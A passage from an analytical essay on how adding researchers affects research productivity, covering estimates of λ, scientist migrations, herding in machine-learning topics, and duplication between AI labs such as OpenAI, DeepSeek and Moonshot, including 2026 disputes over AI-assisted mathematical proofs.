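Economists have assumed some of the most common values of λ rather than estimating them. In their slides, Bloom and colleagues give three reasons for using λ = 1: a different value would change only the size of the decline in research productivity, spending already reflects differences in researchers' talent, and economists have reached "no consensus on the right value of λ". They repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75 only to check how much their results depended on λ, though readers sometimes treat that figure as a finding.

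Many questions about growth don't require an estimate of λ. Jones and Williams avoided one in 1998 by using measured returns to research, and in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* they treated λ as an assumption whose effects they could examine. Charles Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) used the ratio of λ to β to calculate how much growth came from the rising number of researchers. These approaches are reasonable for studying slow, steady growth, but they are of little help in predicting what happens when research effort suddenly multiplies, so many models of AI takeoff also have to assume a value for λ.

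### A chess program with better data

Software can provide more informative data than a national economy. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having different versions play each other on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort from 2013 to 2024 by the number of tests per day. They measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well, and counted a gain of 100 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, as a doubling of efficiency.

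The number of tests varied much more independently of the program's efficiency than research effort did in the American data. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48. The implied r is 0.83, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of 1.

Dividing the average growth rates would have been misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and tests by 23 per cent, which suggests an r of 2.4, about three times the estimate from the full data. Dividing the rates works when both efficiency and tests have grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

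The λ of 0.39 is one of the better statistical estimates, but it measures the effect of computer tests and leaves out the number of programmers and the quality of their ideas. If tests and programmers have equal weight in research effort and the number of programmers stayed constant, the exponent on tests would be half of λ, so λ would be about 0.8. If the number of programmers grew in proportion to tests, λ would be 0.39.

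The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Developers may run more tests when they have a promising idea, which would make testing look more productive than it is. They may also run more tests when progress has stalled, which would make testing look less productive than it is.

Erdil and colleagues also examined four fields for which they had much less information, essentially one average rate of progress per field. They counted the people who had published on each field and combined the data with a very broad initial guess about λ, centred on 1.

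| Field | Central estimate of λ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |

The central estimates are all above 1, but this is not evidence that researchers in these fields benefit from crowding. The ranges are wide because λ and β can't be separated using a single rate of progress, and much of each estimate comes from the initial guess.

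All of these results depend on who counts as a researcher in the field. Suppose the number of people working on a new type of program rises from 10 to 100, the number working on related programs worldwide rises by 20 per cent, and progress speeds up by half. The narrow count implies a λ of 0.18 and the broad count a λ of 2.2. Neither count is obviously right, because ideas from related work can help the new field, but most of the people doing that work aren't trying to improve the new type of program.

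### When many researchers arrive at once

Wars and political upheavals have sometimes moved large numbers of scientists for reasons unrelated to how promising their fields were. These natural experiments avoid the problem of smooth growth. If the number of researchers in a field rises by 10 per cent and λ is 0.5, total progress should rise by 4.9 per cent and output per researcher should fall by 4.7 per cent. If λ is 0.2, the rise should be only 1.9 per cent and the fall 7.3 per cent. Estimating λ therefore requires data on total progress as well as on the productivity of the existing researchers, which can fall even when the newcomers add to the total.

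George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects of an influx of researchers in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). After 1992, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had concentrated on different topics, so the newcomers competed much more directly with some Americans than others. This let Borjas and Doran compare Americans whose research overlapped with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

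The Americans in the overlapping fields published less after the Soviet mathematicians arrived. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write exceptionally influential papers. The Soviet mathematicians' papers roughly made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total. Taken at face value, this implies a λ close to zero.

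But universities had a limited number of jobs for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. If a Soviet mathematician took a job that an American would otherwise have had, the number of working mathematicians didn't increase. Even where it did, a journal that published a hundred papers a year would still publish a hundred, though perhaps better ones. Borjas and Doran's results are strong evidence that scientists compete for positions and attention, but weaker evidence about how many theorems a larger group could prove.

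In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger reached a much more favourable conclusion about an earlier migration. After the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, some chemists moved to the United States. Patenting by American inventors then rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

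The chemists might have moved because their fields were already growing in America, so the three economists also used the fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they came, to predict which fields the émigrés would work in. This confirmed that patenting had risen substantially. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields, and the émigrés didn't make existing inventors more productive.

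That last finding makes the 31 per cent difficult to convert into a λ. If the number of inventors also rose by 31 per cent, output per inventor stayed the same, which would fit a λ of 1. But the émigrés also brought knowledge that Americans lacked, so A rose along with L, and part of the increase in patenting may have come from the rise in A. Some of the new inventors may also have left other fields, where patenting would then have fallen, so American chemistry as a whole could have gained less than the émigrés' fields did.

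The two migrations also differed in how much room there was for newcomers. A patent office can grant any number of patents, and companies could hire more chemists if their inventions made money, while mathematicians depended much more on a fixed supply of university posts. Both migrations moved scientists between countries and put them in contact with new colleagues without increasing the number of scientists in the world, so they are mostly evidence about what happened in the receiving country.

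Departures allow a similar test. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany after the Nazi government dismissed many of their colleagues. Those who stayed should have published more if crowding within their department had held them back, and less if they had depended on the dismissed colleagues for ideas. Waldinger found no evidence that the loss of colleagues changed their productivity, so either both effects were small or they cancelled out. Scientists in the same department often work on different problems, so this doesn't show what happens to direct competitors.

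*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, examines fields in which one of 452 eminent life scientists had died while still active. The scientist's collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but other researchers published more, by about 8 per cent in an early version of the study. These outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

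This is evidence of crowding, but hardly of two teams making the same discovery. The outsiders drew on different earlier research than the star's group did, and they seem to have stayed away while the star dominated the field. A famous scientist may deter others from entering in a way that an additional junior researcher doesn't. The result is therefore more about who leads a field than how many people work in it.

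### A plausible range, and its limits for AI

This evidence is compatible with almost any λ between about 0.2 and 1. Values near 0.2 come mainly from patent equations, which probably underestimate λ because of errors in measuring research and the overlap between researchers and existing knowledge. A λ of 1 would require that races, coordination and waiting barely reduce research output. A value between 0.4 and 0.8 seems easier to defend than either extreme, but this is a judgement based on the known biases, and no study has established it.

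Even a precise historical estimate might not apply to AI research, because the human research workforce has grown slowly, leaving time to train people, build laboratories and open new fields. If newcomers spread across new fields, λ can be close to 1 for the whole economy even though adding people to any one field would yield much less. AI systems that multiplied within a few months and all worked on improving AI would have much less time and room to spread out.

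Two of the problems that lower measured λ among human researchers would disappear with AI, because copies of one model have equal ability and adding more of them doesn't bid up researchers' wages. Trammell's proposed experiment, which uses AI agent populations of different sizes, could also separate λ from β more cleanly than any migration of scientists has.

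## Do machine-learning researchers crowd onto the same topics?

A growing field loses little to duplication if its newcomers spread out over new problems. Machine learning is a good field for checking whether they do, because few have grown as fast. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) counted the AI papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. AI made up 20 per cent of the papers posted there in the first half of 2020, and 94 per cent of all the AI papers they counted had appeared after 2012. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020.

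### Why researchers follow the crowd

Credit is one reason machine-learning researchers crowd onto the same topics. They compare their methods on benchmarks, which are standard datasets and tasks with agreed scoring. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes how benchmarks coordinate researchers around shared problems. A high score also helps a researcher's career, while somebody who works on an unfamiliar problem must first persuade reviewers that it matters. The same motive may draw in people from other fields. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may choose a topic because it lets them use AI, which attracts attention, rather than because it is important.

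Popular methods also come with better software, more data and more colleagues who can help, so each new user makes them more attractive to the next. An idea may also succeed because it suits the available computers, an effect the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons, date from the 1950s and 1980s. As Klinger and colleagues recount, researchers could use them at scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to chips developed for video games.

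Researchers also learn from each other's choices. Suppose two methods look equally good in advance, and each researcher in turn runs a small private test that identifies the better one 70 per cent of the time. Everyone can see what earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. Once one method is two researchers ahead, the next person should choose it even if her own test favoured the other, because two results outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their tests never influence which method the field chooses. Economists call this an information cascade. The crowd settles on the worse method about 16 per cent of the time, however large it grows, whereas a hundred researchers who pooled their results would almost never do so.

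### Too many people on the best problem

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how scientists should divide themselves between rival approaches to a problem. If they all choose the approach most likely to work, nobody tries the others. Kitcher argued that wanting credit can lead some scientists to a less crowded approach, where they may have a better chance of being first.

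Suppose twenty researchers want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can work. Approach A has an 80 per cent chance of being the right one, and approach B has 20 per cent. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving the problem. If several succeed, one of them gets the credit at random.

| How researchers choose | On A | On B | Chance that somebody solves it |
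|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier approach | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Everyone maximizes their own chance of credit | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| The best division for the group | 12 | 8 | 98% |

Ambition halves the chance of failure, but it still leaves six too few researchers on B.

According to Klinger and colleagues' summary, the economists Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani found that when people choose between problems, competition draws too much effort to those with the highest apparent returns and leaves others unsolved. The same example illustrates this if A and B are separate problems worth 80 and 20, and each researcher has a 30 per cent chance of solving the one they choose. Researchers seeking the largest expected reward again split 18 to 2. The eighteenth researcher on A can expect a reward of 4.4 but adds less than 0.1 to the expected value of what the group solves, because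 the other seventeen would almost certainly have solved A anyway. The same researcher would add 2.9 by moving to B. As in a patent race, most of the reward for joining a popular problem would otherwise have gone to people already working on it.

Klinger and colleagues also describe two models in which the problem is worse because the benefits of some research come later. In Daron Acemoglu's model, researchers improve the dominant technology and neglect an alternative that society may later need. In Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus's model, firms race towards discoveries that pay off soon, although other lines of research would lead to more valuable discoveries later.

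### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tested this with the 1.84 million papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the abstracts into 750 topics. After discarding 193 topics that were too general or hard to interpret, they calculated several measures of diversity. One is equivalent to the chance that two random papers share a main topic. Another also accounts for how different the topics are.

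On both of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third kind of measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier. So AI research stopped becoming broader even as the number of papers kept rising quickly, though it did not clearly become narrower over the decade.

These measures also miss much of what matters for λ. If a field doubles in size and the newcomers divide among its topics in the same proportions as before, diversity stays the same but every topic has twice as many people working on it. Crowding then depends on whether the number of good ideas within each topic has also doubled, which a topic model can't measure.

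Companies seem to contribute to the concentration. In equal samples of 1,000 papers, Klinger and colleagues found that those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies worked more on deep learning, advertising and computer hardware, and less on health care and ethics. But the difference was less clear in a comparison of 188 individual organisations that allowed for how much each had published. Companies were narrower by more than chance could easily explain in only 5 of the 18 estimates. Some of the narrowest organisations for their size were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

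The data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers who used to work on separate problems, such as translation and robotics, have since taken up large language models, so a new count might well show less diversity. It might also show that language models have split into many topics, as computer vision did.

Datasets show a clearer trend. Koch and colleagues grouped 43,140 AI papers from 2015 to 2020 by task. Within these groups, researchers increasingly used the same few datasets, and a small number of elite institutions had created many of the most popular ones. Researchers also often borrowed datasets created for other tasks. This is good evidence that researchers converged on the same tests, but weaker evidence that they converged on the same ideas, since they can try many different methods on one dataset.

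### Old papers at the top of large fields

Even if researchers try different ideas, the field may not notice the good ones. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that this is more likely when a field publishes a very large number of papers. Overloaded readers understand new work by comparing it to papers they already know, so authors stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, and none may get enough to spread.

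Chu and Evans tested this with 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked each subject's fifty most-cited papers every year and measured the correlation between one year's order and the next, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. The estimated correlation rises from 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest subjects they plot. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

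Some of the stability in citation rankings could be a statistical effect of size. Chance changes a paper's yearly citations by about a fifth if it gets 20 a year, which is enough to reshuffle a ranking, but by only about 2 per cent if it gets 2,000. The top papers in a large field would therefore keep their places more often even if researchers there read and cited in the same way as those in small fields.

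Chu and Evans also find that the share of papers that disrupt earlier work falls from 49 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13 per cent in those with 100,000. But they measure this with the disruption score, which tends to be lower for papers with long reference lists, as critics of the research on team size pointed out.

Fields also tend to settle on a fruitful approach as they mature, and that approach then attracts more people. In that case, a stable set of leading papers would be a cause of growth rather than a harmful result of it. Chu and Evans found that a field's size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

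A field can progress quickly even when its leading papers change slowly. Forethought's estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months is for a field that was already very large. In Chu and Evans's data, the few new papers that reach the top of a large field usually get there in less than a year, compared with about nine years in a small one, so large fields can evidently adopt some new ideas very quickly. The papers most at risk of being overlooked are those whose value takes longer to recognize.

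### Scientists who use AI

AI may also change which topics scientists in other fields choose. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI. The study left out computer science and mathematics, so its results don't describe machine-learning researchers. Most of the period predates language models.

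Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of this gap could exist even if AI didn't raise output, because scientists who publish more have more chances to be counted as AI users. If each paper has a 1 per cent chance of involving AI, a scientist with thirty papers has a 26 per cent chance of being counted, compared with 3 per cent for a scientist with three. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. More recent estimates are smaller. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which language models raised output by between 24 and 89 per cent, depending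 on the field and the author's background.

Hao and colleagues also report that AI shrinks the range of topics by 4.63 per cent. They used a language model to place each paper at a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its most distant paper. They repeated this 1,000 times per field and found that the typical distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. This doesn't mean that scientists abandoned one topic in twenty, or that science as a whole became narrower. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might also resemble each other more than papers in general do. Comparing AI with other methods would show whether it is unusual.

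Their explanation for the narrowing is still plausible. Scientists used AI most on topics that already had plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference. If AI makes data-rich problems easier to study, scientists have a reason not to study the others.

The third main result is that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22 per cent, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so if 9 pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20 per cent. A 22 per cent reduction would leave about 7 linked pairs. Hao and colleagues suggest that researchers are crowding around popular AI papers without noticing each other, which would lead to more overlapping work. But they also found that papers citing AI research covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers citing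 other research. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method have no reason to cite each other.

They also offer more direct evidence of overlap. Among papers that cited the same earlier work, the closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 77 per cent closer together than the closest pairs that did. Some of this may be chance, because the sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the smallest distance tends to shrink as a sample grows.

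Newer evidence on how AI affects the range of topics is mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 and finds that language models pull research towards the centre of a field. In medicine, they first widened the range of topics and later narrowed it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points to some areas where AI has instead directed scientists to less explored topics.

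If scientists rely on the same AI tools, repeating a study may also become a less useful check. If the errors in any two studies of the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred studies is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

### When concentration is the right choice

If ten teams test ten methods on ten different datasets, nobody can tell whether the best result came from the best method or the easiest data. A shared benchmark solves this problem and lets other teams drop the methods that perform worse. The concentration that Koch and colleagues measured may therefore prevent some wasted work, though researchers may also neglect problems that have no benchmark.

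A promising method can deserve most or even all of a field's effort. In the example of two approaches to one problem, suppose that each researcher on the right approach has a 3 per cent chance of solving it instead of 30 per cent. All twenty should then work on A, because even the twentieth adds 1.3 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first researcher on B would add only 0.6. The group should start to divide only when it has more than about 46 members. On hard problems, apparent herding may therefore be the best plan until the field becomes very large.

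Exploring distant topics also has a drawback. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI leads scientists to fill gaps in areas they already understand, and only very capable AI leads them to more novel research. The more novel research doesn't always make the economy grow faster, because discoveries that are far apart support each other less.

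### How to tell focus from herding

We can't detect crowding by comparing the average researcher's expected reward on popular and unpopular topics. In the example with separate problems, A worth 80 and B worth 20, the 18 researchers on A can each expect a reward of 4.4 and the two on B can each expect 5.1. These averages are close because researchers move to wherever they expect to do best. But one more researcher would add about 75 times as much value on B as on A. To detect crowding, we would need to know how much the whole field gains when one more researcher joins each topic.

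A funder could measure this by taking researchers who are willing to work on either a popular or a neglected topic and assigning them at random. The main difficulty is that a topic's value can take decades to become clear. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything", according to a 2017 article by James Somers that Klinger and colleagues quote. A five-year experiment in the 1990s would probably have found that neural networks deserved fewer researchers.

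Information cascades would be easier to test for. Researchers could rate several methods after trying them, and then rate them again after learning which are most popular. If the ratings moved strongly towards the popular methods, a method's popularity would be poor evidence of its quality.

Even clear evidence that researchers herd onto a topic wouldn't show that they repeat each other's work, because a topic can contain many ideas. In the earlier model, researchers choose at random among equally good ideas. If a thousand researchers all work on one topic with 10,000 ideas, only about 5 per cent of their discoveries will be multiples, and λ is 0.95. If they divide evenly among ten topics with 50 ideas each, the field looks far more diverse, but 69 per cent of their discoveries will be multiples, and λ is 0.31.

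Duplication also depends on how much researchers tell each other. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, argue that people who compete to be first hold back their results, so others test the same hypotheses again, and that large numbers of AI agents would do the same without a shared record of what they had tried. They don't measure how often this happens. Published papers can't show it either, because they leave out most failed experiments and whatever companies keep secret. Measuring duplication directly would require records of the experiments, including the failures.

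## How much do competing AI laboratories reinvent each other's techniques?

AI companies don't let outsiders compare records of experiments, including failed ones, across companies, so there is no public measure of how many experiments they duplicate. We can only judge from what they publish and from a few cases in which rivals reached similar results within months of each other.

### What the laboratories stopped publishing

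OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design, mixture of training data and the computing power used. In March 2022 DeepMind published a study, based on training more than 400 models, of how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Any competitor who read it could skip most of those runs.

This openness largely ended in 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March, omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google had described PaLM in detail in 2022 but withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in May 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic.

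The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI companies on disclosure. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the questions and the companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 edition, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partner companies and users.

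A company could score well on this index without describing any failed experiments. Failures probably matter more for duplication than successes do, because competitors can learn something about what worked by using a released model, but they have to discover most of the failed approaches themselves.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with one attempt at each. Its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent.

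OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It also published a few complete chains of reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again. But it didn't publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. It otherwise hid the full chains from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

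Outsiders had to guess the rest. One popular guess was that a second model graded every step of the reasoning, an idea OpenAI had published in 2023. Another was tree search, in which a program explores many branches of a solution, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo explored moves in Go.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI's. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on the method. The same day, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 and described its training.

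DeepSeek's paper first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason without worked examples. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If four of sixteen answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during this training. R1 itself, which also learned from worked examples, reached 79.8 per cent, about the same as o1.

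Moonshot's method was similar to DeepSeek's in outline but differed in detail. Both rewarded the model for its final answer and compared each answer's reward with the average for several answers. Moonshot used neither tree search nor a model that graded each step. DeepSeek said it had tried both but hadn't got them to work well.

| Part of the method | Where DeepSeek and Moonshot probably got it |
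|---|---|
| Confidence that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works at scale | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| Comparing each answer with the average of a group | Published research, including a DeepSeek paper from February 2024 |
| Rewarding the final answer, without tree search or graded steps | Mostly their own experiments |
| The style of the reasoning | Their own training, and perhaps o1's printed examples and model-written text on the web |

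Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led to o1. This is fairly strong evidence of reinvention, because OpenAI had little reason to credit a competitor. But OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Later, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it hadn't done so deliberately, though the web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models.

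That text may have made DeepSeek's base model easier to train, but it is unlikely to have supplied the training method, because OpenAI had hidden almost all of o1's reasoning and R1-Zero improved by being rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have learned from OpenAI that the goal was reachable, then repeated much of the work of reaching it. They also repeated some of each other's work, since neither could have read the other's report before finishing its own.

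### News without a method

Announcing a success but not the method can cause more duplication than saying nothing. Suppose a laboratory can think of four approaches to a problem, each costing $10 million to test. It believes there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them works, and success would be worth $60 million. The first test has a 5 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is only $3 million and the laboratory doesn't run it.

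Then a competitor announces that one of the four works, without saying which. The first test now has a 25 per cent chance of success, worth $15 million, so the laboratory goes ahead. If it tests the approaches one at a time, it will run 2.5 tests on average, of which 1.5 will fail. The competitor may already have run the same failed tests. If the competitor had published its method, the laboratory would have needed only one test.

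Some announcements in mathematics now leave competitors unsure whether to keep working on a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examined it. Checking first is reasonable, but meanwhile anyone else working on the problem doesn't know what the proof contains or whether it is right.

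### Rival proofs about fluids

A rumour had already started one such race. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating in a personal capacity, had spent about a year on such problems. They used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced blowups by applying an irregular outside force to the fluid, and Buckmaster and Alpöge extended their method to work with a smooth force (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

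| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Prove a blowup for Euler with a smooth outside force | |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two famous problems have been solved, and starts its agents on the open ones |
| 5 September | | Agents finish a proof of a blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth outside force |
| 7 September | Publish the Euler result | |
| 8 September | | Publishes the Navier–Stokes result |
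| 20 November | Claim a blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force | |

The September results only partly overlapped. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents also proved a blowup for Euler, but without an outside force, and that the company then moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, said that its Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar approach.

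Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on the pair's unpublished work, including drafts kept in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. At first it said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. After investigating, it ruled out any effect from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

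Two groups are unlikely to choose the same unusual method by chance, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing this one. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, and the official problem statement allows an outside force. OpenAI says it assigned different groups of agents to every version of the problem, including those with a force. Its agents could therefore have found the method without seeing anything the pair wrote. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, and Gusev and Bernal Neira say they can't settle it either.

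Even if the rumour was the only influence, it changed what OpenAI worked on and when. It also contributed to a rush. Buckmaster apologized for the state of the September papers and said outside pressure had forced the pair to publish before they were ready. Their November claim was also incomplete when they posted it, because it depended on numerical data they hadn't yet released. Mathematicians were still reviewing OpenAI's proof too. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the computer-checked version didn't match the written one. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs, which would mean its agents had duplicated some of their own work.

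Disputes like this could make duplication worse. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone raced to finish a problem after hearing of someone else's early progress, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. Some mathematicians already worry about using the companies' tools. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to another OpenAI result. Notebookcheck reports that an OpenAI researcher told him they hadn't, but Thom thought this ruled out only direct access to his sessions, not their use in training.

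The most famous problems may attract rivals even without a rumour. On the day of their November claim about fluids, Alpöge also announced that, with Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Hours later another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If both proofs are correct, this is a multiple discovery of the kind Merton collected, though a second proof may still teach mathematicians something.

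### How techniques spread anyway

AI companies can't keep a technique to themselves for long, partly because their researchers change jobs. California, where many of them are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. Researchers who leave can't legally take documents, but they remember which ideas failed.

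If AI systems did most of the research, fewer researchers would carry knowledge of failed experiments from one company to another. Trammell expects that AI systems won't leave to start competing companies the way people do, and points to growth models in which this greatly speeds up progress.

Papers and open weights, which anyone can download, spread techniques faster. After DeepSeek published R1, other researchers could start from its method instead of guessing how o1 worked. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the method on a small scale, using a number puzzle. The paper also described what hadn't worked, which was useful because companies rarely publish failures.

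Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, can replace much of the work. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter open model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's AIME score to 47 per cent, while training on R1's answers raised it to 72.6 per cent. In *s1* (January 2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model, and it outperformed the preview of o1 on AIME.

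Companies try to block distillation of their models when they haven't agreed to it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation reduces duplication, but it also reduces the reward for doing the original work and may leave companies with models that make similar mistakes.

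### What the lag between models can show

Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that open models take about a year to match the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated a lag of about three months. Such a short lag is good evidence that no company keeps a large lead in performance for long, but it is weak evidence about how much companies duplicate each other's work.

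The time a laboratory takes to match a competitor's result is not enough to tell how much of the competitor's work it repeated. If laboratory B matches laboratory A three months later, B may have read A's paper and spent those months applying it, repeating almost nothing. Or both may have spent two years on the same experiments, with B starting three months later and repeating nearly everything. B could also have reached the same score by using a different technique or more computing power.

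Release dates can also be much later than the discoveries behind them. DeepSeek's R1 came 130 days after the preview of o1, but Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a new method for mathematical reasoning. If that work led to o1, OpenAI's research lead was much longer than 130 days. Researchers would learn more about duplication by checking even a small random sample of two companies' experiment logs for questions that both had tested than by estimating the lag precisely.

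### What separation could cost

Without access to such logs, we can still calculate how much separation would slow progress in an extreme case. If five equal laboratories share nothing and each has a fifth of the field's total research effort L, each progresses at a rate of θ · (L/5)^λ · A^(−β). If they pooled their effort, the rate would be θ · L^λ · A^(−β), which is 5^λ times as high. With constant effort, the pooled laboratory would reach any later level of technology in 1/5^λ of the time, whatever the value of β.

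The last column of the table assumes instead that half of the others' work already reaches each laboratory. Each then benefits from 60 per cent of the total effort, and pooling multiplies its pace by (1/0.6)^λ.

| λ | Gain from pooling if they share nothing | Time to make one laboratory's yearly progress | Gain if half the work already spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
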